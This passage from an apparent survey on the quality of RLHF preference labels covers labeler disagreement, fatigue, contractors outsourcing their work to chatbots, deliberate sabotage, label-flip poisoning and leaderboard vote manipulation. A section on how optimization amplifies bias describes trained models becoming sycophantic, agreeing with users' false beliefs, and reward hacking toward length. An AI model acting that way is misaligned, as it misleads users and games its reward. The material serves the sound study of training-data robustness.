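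Two cooperative labelers who both follow Grice's maxim of quality can also contradict each other without either making an error. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that labelers who disagreed on a comparison often differed over formatting, personal taste, or whether and how the model should refuse. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic differences, which a model could learn, from random ones.

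Careful annotators can also disagree. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were. Their ratings were stable when they saw a pair again in reverse order, and in one round they gave identical responses the top score in 15 of 16 checks. Yet their agreement with each other about similarity of meaning was only 0.33 on a kappa-like scale. Preferences usually leave even more room for taste than these similarity ratings do.

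Low agreement is therefore a reason to look more closely at a labeler, but it is not enough to remove her. The case for removal was strong in *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* (2020), where seven crowd workers between them chose a clearly worse response 54 times and agreed with others less than chance would predict. It was weaker in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), which left out one of six annotators because their agreement with the rest was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among the other five. Most of the disagreements among those five were between a tie and a definite choice, so the sixth may only have used ties differently.

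*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used attention tests for 9.4% of its training tasks and later required annotators to explain 28% of their choices in writing. The project removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. Written reasons can show that an annotator who disagrees with others read both answers. Removing people for low agreement may not help. The researchers on the 2020 summary project tried leaving out such labelers and saw no improvement.

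### Three students and 3,565 tweets

A single agreement rate can also hide a decline. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, recorded the time of every label as three students judged the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Overall kappa was 0.76, conventionally considered excellent, but kappa by batch fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last, with the sharpest drop between the fourth and fifth.

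The average run of identical labels lengthened from about 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a shift to "autopilot", because long runs became more common in the same batches where agreement fell.

The rise is small, though, and was clear for only two of the three students. If the labels in the finished dataset were put in random order, runs would average about 1.6 labels. A student who came to label 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would produce runs averaging about 1.9, even if she considered each tweet carefully. So the longer runs may only reflect a change in how often the students used each label. Fatigue could have caused that change, if "neutral" was the easy choice, but the runs alone can't show this.

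The best predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the three students had labeled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labeled within a minute and 0.65 for those spread over more than a day. The researchers suggest that people who work at the same time share a context and similar energy levels, and that university deadlines spread out the labeling of later batches. Speed didn't explain the decline in agreement. The students went from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but most of the speedup came before agreement fell, and they agreed just as often on tweets they had labeled quickly.

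However, the most spread-out batches were also the last ones, so the effect of the time gap is hard to separate from that of fatigue. Near-perfect agreement on a subjective task is also a little suspicious. The students couldn't see each other's labels in the software, but they may have talked if they were sitting together. The study had only three students, one task and no preference labels, so it is more useful for deciding what an audit should record than for estimating how quickly labelers tire.

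### When everyone's judgment shifts together

If all three students had tired in the same way, they might have gone on agreeing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that something like this happens in RLHF. A labeler who has spent weeks reading about abuse and suicide might begin to favor answers that offer immediate comfort. Their formula lets the scores depend on her state, $s$, and averages over the states in which people worked:

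$$\bar p(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A(s)-r_B(s))}}\right]$$

How good an answer seems to a labeler can depend on the labeler's state, such as fatigue. Standard RLHF fits one score per answer to choices averaged over these states, as if everyone had judged in the same state. In the simplest case, a fraction $f$ of labels come from people whose state changes their chance of choosing answer A by $\delta$, and the average moves by $f\delta$. If 20% of labels shift toward A by 15 percentage points, a pair that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47, and the reward model scores A about 0.12 higher than the other answer. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove this error.

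Agreement checks can entirely miss the effects of strain on labelers. Suppose rested labelers choose a careful answer over a comforting one 60% of the time. Two of them will agree 52% of the time. If strain leads all of them to choose the comforting answer 70% of the time, agreement rises to 58%, although the majority preference has reversed. Testing the reward model on more labels from the same people wouldn't reveal the problem either.

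Shared conditions also make a shift harder to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 labelers working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within a group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent labelers. When each labeler votes once on an evenly split pair, the standard error rises from 1.6 percentage points to about 7, so a shift of 3 points would be indistinguishable from sampling noise.

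These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured such an effect in preference data, or the correlation between RLHF labelers that the calculation assumes. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their idea as a hypothesis to test. It would gain support if labelers' preferences drifted as their exposure to distressing material grew, even after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, and lose support if their choices stayed stable. Testing this directly requires records of who labeled what, when, and after what other work, and the companies that run the labeling usually hold those records.

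## Reports from paid labeling work

The companies that hold these records rarely publish them, so most of what outsiders know about how labelers behave comes from leaked documents, interviews and surveys. These sources can show what some labelers do and why, but they are much weaker evidence of how many do it.

### Labelers who hand the work to a chatbot

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media published two reports on people who do this work for OpenAI. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) described a project in which hundreds of contractors help improve ChatGPT's replies to real users. A contractor reads a user's prompt, summarizes what she thinks the user wants, then rates and critiques a set of replies. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human reviewers.

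Much of paid labeling work is writing, which a chatbot can do in seconds. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that employers had dismissed several contractors for using one. The report draws on interviews and internal documents, including one that describes projects with more than ten thousand contractors. One contractor, who admitted using AI after needing "a little boost", supplied what looked like a termination letter about the "authenticity" of their work. Another said such dismissals happen all the time, and among thousands of contractors "there are tons that have been caught".

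The people who catch labelers using AI are also contractors. They look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation such as too many em dashes, and work that arrives very quickly. Their instructions forbid them to use AI detection tools, as unreliable, or to use AI themselves, even for translation. They must judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and must not tell a labeler why they suspect her, because that would help her hide her AI use.

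The secrecy makes sense for catching cheats, but it also prevents an honest labeler who types fast and often uses dashes from finding out what she needs to explain. Nobody has published the reviewers' error rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labelers use AI, and reviewers flag 80% of the AI users and 5% of everyone else. They would flag 80 AI users and 45 honest people, so more than a third of those flagged would be innocent.

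Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. Mercor replied that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them. The reply supports the contractors' account that the practice exists, but it doesn't show how many people Mercor misses or what happens to work already submitted.

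A New Scientist investigation in mid-2026 also found that many people paid to train advanced models do their tasks with chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to an Albanian summary, *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026). A forum post by the user Infrapink quotes two of the workers under false names. "Alice" feels no guilt about it and says that only the sloppiest users get caught, because anyone else can tell the chatbot to avoid the usual signs. If she is right, the workers who are dismissed are mostly those who hid their chatbot use poorly.

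"Bob" worked for Outlier, a labeling platform owned by the data company Scale AI. He used AI against the rules and was then promoted to a job that included catching others who did the same. He looked for chatbots in screenshots that a monitoring program took of workers' desktops at random intervals. He said management wavered between "light tolerance" and an outright ban. When managers tolerate chatbot use, it is hard to say whether a labeler who uses one is quietly violating the rules or following the rules actually in force.

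### Measurements from 2023

The best-known estimates of how many crowd workers use language models come from summarizing tasks, not preference labeling. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) reran an older summarizing task on Mechanical Turk. Using workers' keystrokes and a program trained to recognize machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of workers had used a language model for the task.

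A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that about 30% of workers used language models when they received no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use the models and making them harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half.

That reduction is better evidence about motives than anything in the interviews because it comes from an experiment. Some workers evidently used a chatbot because it was easy and nobody had objected, while others kept using one after being asked not to. The request also had a downside, since workers who received it wrote summaries with fewer of the keywords that carried essential information.

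The machine-assisted summaries were good but similar to one another. In preference data, that similarity could do more harm than poor quality. If a thousand labelers ask the same chatbot which answer is better, all of their labels will reflect its biases, and the project's agreement rate will rise.

None of these percentages carries over directly to labelers in 2026. Summarizing a text is a task well suited to a chatbot, whereas someone who only has to click on one of two answers saves more time by not reading them than by asking a chatbot. Contracts like Mercor's forbid the use of AI, and platforms like Outlier monitor labelers' screens, but chatbots have also become much better and their output harder to recognize. There seems to be no comparable estimate for today's specialist labelers. Some projects require a written explanation as a sign that the labeler read both answers, but this is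 now weaker evidence that she did, because a chatbot can write the explanation.

### Spam in a project for Google

A 2025 report by Sam Blum in the business magazine Inc. used internal documents from Scale AI to describe shoddy work by unqualified contractors on the training of Google's Gemini models (Techmeme, *Internal docs*). Scale was supposed to staff the program, called Bulba Experts, with experts in the relevant fields, according to Landymore in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into...*. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with what the documents call spam: gibberish, incorrect information, and "thought processes" written by GPT.

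Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers got paid because there were too few people to track them down. Some who got caught came back by using a VPN, which disguises a user's location. A former manager said that nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees the client required, and another team at Scale had once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group.

Supervisors were advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, the kind of tool that the OpenAI contractors' instructions later rejected. Memos also called for refusing or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such a rule excludes every honest worker in those countries and does little to stop a spammer who uses a VPN.

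Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything. The company doesn't deny that there was spam, so the dispute is over how much of it reached customers. In a passage quoted by *AI Management* (2025), Inc. says only that the episode raises the question of whether unqualified workers had muddied Google's data.

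The documents fit both accounts, since a company would write memos about spam whether or not it was succeeding in removing it. The former manager's remark about staffing suggests that it was failing, but this is one person's recollection, and the figure of 800 comes from the same person.

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI-training platforms. One advertisement shows a dashboard from Outlier. These sales undermine qualification checks, because the person who passed them may not be the one doing the work. They also undermine audits that compare a labeler's answers with her earlier ones, because two people may have used the same account.

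### What the job rewards

Many labelers have practical reasons to hurry. The Alphabet Workers Union, which is part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 in depth. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports these results:

- Median pay was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week.
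- 66% spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when there were no tasks.
- Of those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately.
- 87% said that they regularly got tasks for which they had no adequate training.

A worker with median pay and hours who also spends eight unpaid hours a week waiting for tasks earns $435 for 37 hours, or less than $12 an hour. She can't shorten the wait, but she can complete more tasks while they are available.

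AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 in-depth interviews with workers at Outlier and its competitors, describes how the time limits work. An on-screen timer records each task. Workers who need longer than the allotted time can abandon the task and stop earning, or continue at a reduced rate. On some projects, they get nothing if they haven't finished when the overtime runs out. One teacher in the United States spent two hours correcting a document in which the system had flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one but couldn't find the other before time ran out.

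Suppose a task pays $15 for the first hour and half that rate for up to 30 minutes of overtime. The figures are invented, but the workers describe this pay structure.

| Time taken | Payment | Hourly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| 90 minutes | $18.75 | $12.50 |
| 95 minutes | $0 | $0 |

A conscientious worker who isn't sure how long a task will take risks losing pay, and using a chatbot removes that risk. Under the same rule, workers also lose pay by opting out, so a labeler who realizes 40 minutes into a task that she doesn't know enough to judge it has a strong reason to guess.

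Work can also stop without notice. An investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a writer it calls Katya, who took a job with Mercor after losing her marketing work to AI. She liked the job and thought it paid well. Two days after she started, the project paused, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. On a Sunday evening, Mercor offered her work evaluating chatbot conversations, and the introductory meeting began 45 minutes after she signed. She worked until she had to sleep. Even a careful, honest worker like Katya will probably make more mistakes toward the end if she rates conversations until she can't stay awake. Larger cuts can be just as abrupt. The Daily Dot's *AI firm fires 1,000 contractors* reports that Scale dropped more than 1,000 people by email and said this was not a layoff because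 it affected only contractors on particular projects.

Labelers may not know how their work is judged. For *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors...*, Alba (2023) interviewed six people who rated answers for Google through outside firms. Their pay started at $14 an hour, and deadlines could be as short as three minutes. The questions covered subjects in which they had no particular expertise, such as drug doses and state laws. They said mysterious automated systems graded them. One of them, Ed Stackhouse, said "a type of AI" flagged raters for taking their time. Google disputed this and said the outside firm handled all performance reviews.

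The raters could reach Google only through a comment box on each task. They didn't know which system had written the answers or where their ratings went, so even a rater who wanted to steer the model couldn't have known what effect their ratings would have.

Some apparent carelessness also followed company policy. In its guidelines, Google told raters to look for misleading content using their own knowledge or a quick web search, and said that judging helpfulness didn't require a rigorous fact check. One sample answer dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which Google called a minor error, so a rater who let it pass was cooperating fully. Google said that some raters who worried about accuracy may have been working on tone or presentation. If so, they had misunderstood what their labels were for.

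Google added that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models". This may mean that Google used them only for evaluation. But in standard RLHF, ratings affect a model's output only indirectly, through a reward model, so the statement doesn't establish that the ratings had little influence.

The evidence on working conditions has its own weaknesses. A union that wants to organize these workers ran the survey, and people with grievances may be more willing to answer a survey or talk to a reporter. Pay also varies widely. The advertisement that led Katya to Mercor, for example, offered $45 an hour. None of these accounts compares the same people's labels under better and worse conditions, so they show that labelers have reasons to cut corners but not how much quality suffers.

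### Choosing the worst answer on purpose

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies. The contractor said they sometimes paid no attention and chose at random, and at other times chose the worst output to sabotage the training. They doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

The doubt seems reasonable for a single saboteur. If one labeler in 300 always picks the worse answer, a pair that would otherwise split 73 to 27 splits about 72.8 to 27.2. This assumes that all 300 judge the same pairs or similar ones. If an unusual question goes only to the saboteur, nobody can outvote the false label.

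Sabotage also takes more effort than random clicking, which saves the labeler the trouble of reading. Someone who wants to pick the worst answer has to work out which one it is, and this takes about as much effort as honest labeling and pays no more.

That may be one reason why reports of it are rare. The dismissed contractors, Alice and Bob, Scale's spammers and the workers on Mechanical Turk were all trying to save effort or earn more. Only the fourth contractor describes trying to damage a model, and that contractor apparently just wanted the models to be worse, while the proofs about strategic labelers cover people who want a model to share a particular view. Nobody in these reports describes pushing a chatbot toward their own politics or morals.

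Some labelers might have a motive to sabotage their work. In the union's survey, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. But a grievance is weak evidence of sabotage. Katya had a grievance and was still sorry when the work stopped.

Reports of steering are rare, but this is only moderate evidence that steering itself is rare. Reviewers look for chatbot prose and suspiciously fast work, so they can miss a labeler who reads carefully and then marks down every answer she disagrees with. She also has less reason to tell a journalist about it, particularly if she thinks she is doing the job properly.

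## Simulations of bad feedback

Simulations can show how much harm a saboteur or a random clicker does. Researchers start with labels they treat as correct, corrupt a chosen share of them in a chosen way, and train a system on each version. Any consistent difference between the systems then comes from the corruption. Interviews can't show this, because nobody knows how the model would have turned out without the bad labels.

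### Two ways to spoil 20% of the labels

Suppose that answer A has a true lead of 1 over answer B, so honest labelers pick it 73.1% of the time. If 20% of the labels are then flipped at random, A's share becomes

$$0.8 \times 0.731 + 0.2 \times 0.269 = 0.639$$

The Bradley-Terry formula turns a share of 63.9% into a gap of ln(0.639/0.361), or about 0.57. The learned gap is not much more than half the true one, but A still comes first. In general, if $p$ is an answer's honest share of the votes and $\varepsilon$ is the share of labels flipped, the answer ends up with

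$$0.5 + (1-2\varepsilon)(p-0.5)$$

Flips pull every share toward 50%, but on average they can't reverse the order unless they affect more than half of the labels. (A random click does less damage than a flip, because it is right half the time. It takes 40% random clicks to do as much harm as 20% flips.)

Suppose instead that 20% of the labels come from people who always pick the longer answer. The better answer is the shorter one, with a true lead of 0.3, so honest labelers pick it 57.4% of the time. The other labelers never pick it, so its share is 0.8 × 0.574, or 46%. The learned gap is ln(0.46/0.54), or about −0.16, so the worse answer ranks first.

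| True lead of the better answer | Learned lead, 20% flipped | Learned lead, 20% pick the longer answer and the better one is shorter | Learned lead, 20% pick the longer answer and the better one is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | −0.16 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 2.25 |

With this bias, a shorter answer needs a true lead of more than about 0.51 to be rated higher. A reward model trained on many such pairs can also learn to reward length itself, even on questions no labeler has seen.

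### Simulated teachers for simulated robots

*B-Pref* (2021) turned experiments of this kind into a benchmark. Some of its training runs used as many as 20,000 comparisons, too many to collect from people for every test of an algorithm, so its teachers are short programs with access to the true reward. They compare clips of simulated robots learning to walk on two or four legs, press a button, or sweep an object into a hole.

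One teacher is perfect and always picks the clip with the higher reward. Each of the others has a single fault or habit:

- The random teacher follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so it errs mostly when the clips are close.
- The mistaken teacher reverses the right choice 10% of the time, however obvious it is.
- The skipping teacher gives no label when both clips are poor.
- The undecided teacher calls a tie when the clips are about equally good.
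- The short-sighted teacher gives each step 10% less weight than the one after it. In a 50-step clip, the last seven steps carry just over half the weight.

The researchers tested two algorithms. PrefPPO is an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. PEBBLE lets the robot explore before any feedback arrives, and relabels its old experience whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better in most tasks, especially the two with a robot arm. Both algorithms did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and undecided teachers, but often did badly with the random and mistaken ones. The researchers drew no separate conclusion about the short-sighted teacher.

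On the four-legged robot, the skipping and undecided teachers were more useful than the perfect one, possibly because always picking the slightly better clip makes a slight preference look certain, while a tie shows that the gap is small. This is some evidence that labelers should have skip and tie buttons.

The random teacher's results are hard to compare across tasks because its error rate depends on the scale of the rewards, which differs between tasks. The same setting can produce few errors in one task and many in another.

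Later robotics research, such as *RIME* (2024), reused these teachers. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) argued that several of them don't suit text, because people don't usually judge an answer by its last part. The opposite fault may be more realistic, since *Tracing How Annotators Think* found that people tend to skip the later parts of answers.

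### Corrupted labels for language models

Gao and colleagues corrupted between 5% and 50% of the preferences used to train a small language model on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. They used a larger model trained on human preferences both to supply the labels treated as correct and to measure how often the small model's answers beat those it gave before preference training.

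Each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points up to 30% noise, but by 20 to 30 points above 40%. The trained model still won more than half the time at 45% noise, but at 50%, where the labels carry no information, training made it worse.

The losses accelerate partly because the number of labels needed grows faster and faster as noise rises. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped, detecting which of two answers is better takes roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as it would without flips: 2.8 times as many at 20% noise, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. Gao and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed, so at high noise levels the model was in effect learning from a tiny dataset.

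They tried three kinds of noise: random flips, a Bradley-Terry teacher with adjustable reliability, and random errors in the scores. They found that all three did similar harm at the same error rate, and concluded that the rate matters rather than the type. But none of them favors a feature such as length, so the conclusion applies only to types of random error.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, object that most studies flip labels at a fixed rate, as if mistakes didn't depend on the content. In their simulation, a program gives each pair a flipping probability based on features such as the length of the answers and how predictable the text is. It flips every pair whose probability exceeds 80%, so mistakes are concentrated in particular kinds of pair. The researchers trained a small model, Pythia-1B, with ordinary DPO on two datasets. Accuracy is how often the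 model ranks a pair of test answers correctly. Win rate is how often another AI model prefers Pythia's answers after preference training to its answers before, with ties counting as half.

| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback: accuracy | UltraFeedback: win rate | HH_Golden: accuracy | HH_Golden: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 67% | 99% | 87% |
| 10% | 62% | 60% | 94% | 34% |
| 20% | 59% | 56% | 84% | 30% |
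| 30% | 55% | 65% | 73% | 21% |
| 40% | 52% | 64% | 59% | 27% |

The accuracy figures for HH_Golden suggest that the model learned the mistakes as well as the correct labels. If it judged every flipped kind of pair backward and the rest as well as before, its accuracy would be about 79% with 20% flipped and 60% with 40% flipped. The actual figures were 84% and 59%. By contrast, random flips at these rates would leave the correct answer in the majority for every kind of pair.

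The win rates are harder to interpret. On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the labels cost 53 points of win rate but only 5 points of accuracy. On UltraFeedback the win rate was higher with 40% flipped than with 20%, although accuracy had fallen almost to chance. A model can evidently get worse at ranking answers without getting worse at writing them, and the reverse. (UltraFeedback's first row isn't a clean baseline either. Xu and colleagues removed close pairs before flipping any labels, but kept them in the version without flips.)

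Larger models were also affected. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, ordinary DPO gave Llama-3.1-8B a win rate of 56% and Mistral-7B a win rate of 35%, which means training made Mistral-7B worse.

Corrupting feedback occasionally improves results on one measure. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes training with extra labels marking which of two preferences is stronger. Flipping some of these labels made the model worse at tracking the strength of preferences, but one version got slightly better at predicting which answer people preferred. The researchers think the noise kept that version from fitting the weaker preferences too closely.

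Wrong labels also do harm when they don't depend on anyone's taste. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies training in which a program checks the model's answers against an answer key. Accuracy fell by 1.5% when 10% of the data was wrong and by 9.8% when all of it was. The models also wrote shorter chains of reasoning and could solve fewer problems even when given several attempts.

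An entirely wrong answer key lowers performance by less than 10%, whereas flipping every preference label would train a model to prefer the worse answers. This is probably because a wrong key mostly withholds reward from right answers and seldom rewards any particular wrong answer. The model then learns little and relies on its earlier training. Consistent with this, training on the noisy data did no better than rewarding the model just for using the right format.

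*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) reviews experiments showing that people who sabotage preference data can change how the trained model behaves.

### Bad votes in public rankings

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask two unnamed chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. The site fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes and publishes a ranking, which AI companies cite in their announcements. Researchers also use the votes to train and test reward models.

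In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) treated about 55,000 of these votes as correct and replaced some with random ones. They followed three of the 64 models. With 10% random votes, one rose from 39th place to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st.

These movements look like chance. The model that rose five places with 10% random votes fell two places with 5%. Random votes pull all the models' scores together without favoring any of them, so a model whose neighbors have almost the same score can move up or down. A different random draw might have moved other models.

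Hostile votes push consistently in one direction. When voters who always backed a target model supplied 10% of the votes, the same three models rose from 21st to 17th, from 36th to 29th and from 39th to 28th. (The paper gives the last gain as nine places, which doesn't match the ranks.) The abstract's figure of "up to 5 places" fits the careless voters but understates the effect of the hostile ones. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that roughly a thousand hostile votes could alter the ranking in an offline copy of the site, and that its researchers worked with the site's developers on defenses that make this much more expensive.

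Zhao and colleagues also asked four computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and as much time as they wanted. Agreement was very low, with a kappa of at most 0.27 on any aspect of the answers. A site that removed voters for disagreeing with others would therefore lose many conscientious ones.

The top of the ranking can be even more fragile. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the most influential votes and found that removing two of 57,477 changed which model came first. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, changed the top model by reversing three votes or removing five. Both searches are approximate, so fewer votes might be enough.

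These results depend on choosing exactly the right votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that up to 30 randomly chosen changes hardly affected the ranking. When they required one model to overtake another by more than the margin of error, it took about 13 times as many changes on average. So the top two models were practically tied, and a few votes decided which was listed first. The same thing happens in basketball, where careless voters can't be the cause. Reversing 15 of 109,892 game results changed the top team.

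MT-bench, a smaller set of comparisons, was more robust. Changing its top-ranked model required reversing 46 of 3,355 comparisons, or 1.4%. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert annotators and carefully written questions explain this, but a bigger gap between the top models would also make the ranking harder to change.

### How training amplifies a bias

A leaderboard only reports scores, while RLHF trains a model to pursue them, which can turn a slight bias in the labels into a strong one in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyzes this with a standard formula for the result of ideal training:

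$$\text{new probability} \propto \text{old probability} \times e^{\,w \times \text{score}}$$

Here $w$ is the optimization pressure, or how hard training pushes for high scores. A weaker penalty for differing from the first-stage model means a higher $w$.

Suppose the model originally gave each answer half the time in the pair where the longer, worse answer ended up with a lead of 0.16. If $w$ is 1, it now gives the longer answer 54% of the time, which matches that answer's share of the votes. If $w$ is 10, it does so 83% of the time, and if $w$ is 30, 99% of the time, even though only 20% of the labelers had a fixed preference for length.

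The same process nearly cancels the effect of random flips. Flipping 20% of the labels cut A's lead from 1 to 0.57, but with $w$ at 10 the model still gives A more than 99% of the time. Strong optimization makes the output depend more on which answer leads than on the size of the lead, so it hides random errors and magnifies systematic ones.

Some developers skip the extra training and use best-of-$N$, in which the model writes $N$ answers and the user sees the one with the highest score. The size of the longer answer's lead in score then doesn't matter. If the model writes each of the two answers half the time, the user sees the longer one with probability $1-0.5^N$, which is 94% for four attempts and 99.6% for eight.

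Strong optimization can have the opposite effect of weak optimization. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees half the time and corrects the user half the time. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 90% score 0 and 10% are charming enough to score 3, for an average of 0.3. With $w$ at 0.5, agreement falls to 45%. With $w$ at 2, it rises to 85%, because the formula then gives far more weight to the few answers that score 3. A developer who checked only the average scores, or only a lightly trained model, would expect training to reduce agreement with the false belief.

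The researchers tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. On those questions, best-of-$N$ produced more agreement as $N$ grew, and on the others it produced less. This is good evidence that best-of-$N$ amplifies a reward model's bias, but it doesn't show that labelers caused the bias, because the experiment used already trained reward models and didn't vary the labels.

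Length and style are likely targets for the same reason. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong et al., 2026) describes how reward models overvalue such surface features, which a language model can easily produce more of. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect training to also amplify the effects of strain on labelers.

### Invented faults and real labelers

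The experimenter chose the fault in all of these simulations, so the results show what a fault would do if labelers had it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate what share of the site's visitors vote carelessly, and 10% is a round number. Xu and colleagues' label-flipping program used plausible features, but it started from random settings rather than from a record of anyone's mistakes.

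The "correct" labels are also doubtful. Xu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues treated existing datasets as the truth, so 0% corruption means only that they added no errors to whatever the datasets already contained. Gao and colleagues used as the truth a model trained on people's preferences, including any habits those people shared. If most of them favored long answers, a simulated labeler that judged only the content would count as noisy.

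Real faults also occur together, while *B-Pref* tests them one at a time. Suppose that the better answer is shorter and has a true lead of 0.6. It stays ahead if 20% of labelers always pick the longer answer, or if 20% of all labels are flipped. But if 20% of labelers always pick the longer answer and the others get 20% of their labels backward, the better answer's share of the votes drops to 47%.

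Simulated teachers also don't react to their circumstances. The mistaken teacher in *B-Pref* is wrong 10% of the time from the first comparison to the last, whereas the students who labeled Setswana tweets agreed less and less as the work went on. A simulated teacher's answers wouldn't change with what the job paid or whether anyone checked, but real workers do respond to such things. For example, crowd workers used chatbots less once researchers discouraged it.

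## Tests of learners built to withstand bad feedback

A researcher running a simulation knows which labels are wrong, but a developer with real labels has to infer this from the labels themselves or from who supplied them. Every method for inferring it assumes that labelers have a particular kind of fault, and fails when they have a different one.

### Estimating each labeler's reliability

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating people's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. It treats a labeler as reliable if she usually agrees with other reliable labelers. Because each labeler's estimated reliability depends on the others', a computer starts from a rough guess and improves it step by step.

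Suppose Ann, Bea and Cal compare the same ten pairs of answers. All three agree on five pairs. Cal disagrees with the other two on three pairs, Ann on one, and Bea on one.

1. Start by treating the majority as right. Ann and Bea are then right on 90% of pairs, and Cal on 70%.
2. Use these accuracies to work out how likely each answer is to be the better one. Where Ann disagrees with Bea and Cal, Ann's and Bea's votes cancel out, so Cal's vote decides and the majority is 70% likely to be right.
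3. Recalculate everyone's accuracy, using these probabilities in place of the majority's verdicts. Ann and Bea drop to 89%, and Cal drops to 65%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, at 89% for Ann and Bea and 63% for Cal.

A simple count treats all 2–1 votes alike, but by these estimates the majority is 97% likely to be right when Cal disagrees and only 63% likely when Ann or Bea does. A lone labeler can even be more likely to be right than the two who disagree with her. If she is right 95% of the time and they are each right 75% of the time, her answer is 68% likely to be correct.

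The example assumes that each labeler is equally accurate whichever answer is better. The full method drops this assumption and estimates $C^{(j)}_{t,y}$, the chance that labeler $j$ gives label $y$ when the truth is $t$. Step 2 then becomes

$$P(t \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,y_j}$$

where $\pi_t$ is how often $t$ is the truth. Someone who always votes for the first answer is equally likely to do so whatever the truth is, so her vote cancels out.

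Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply this method to preference labels, with a tie as a third option. When training the language model, they then give more weight to pairs on which reliable labelers agree, so a 3–2 vote no longer counts as much as a 5–0 vote. They report better results than standard methods on alignment benchmarks. The adjustment is mild, since a pair that splits reliable labelers evenly still gets at least half the weight of a unanimous one.

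The Dawid–Skene method needs several people to judge the same pair, which multiplies the cost. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, avoid this by giving each labeler $k$ her own reliability number inside the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(k \text{ prefers } A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k (r_A-r_B)}}$$

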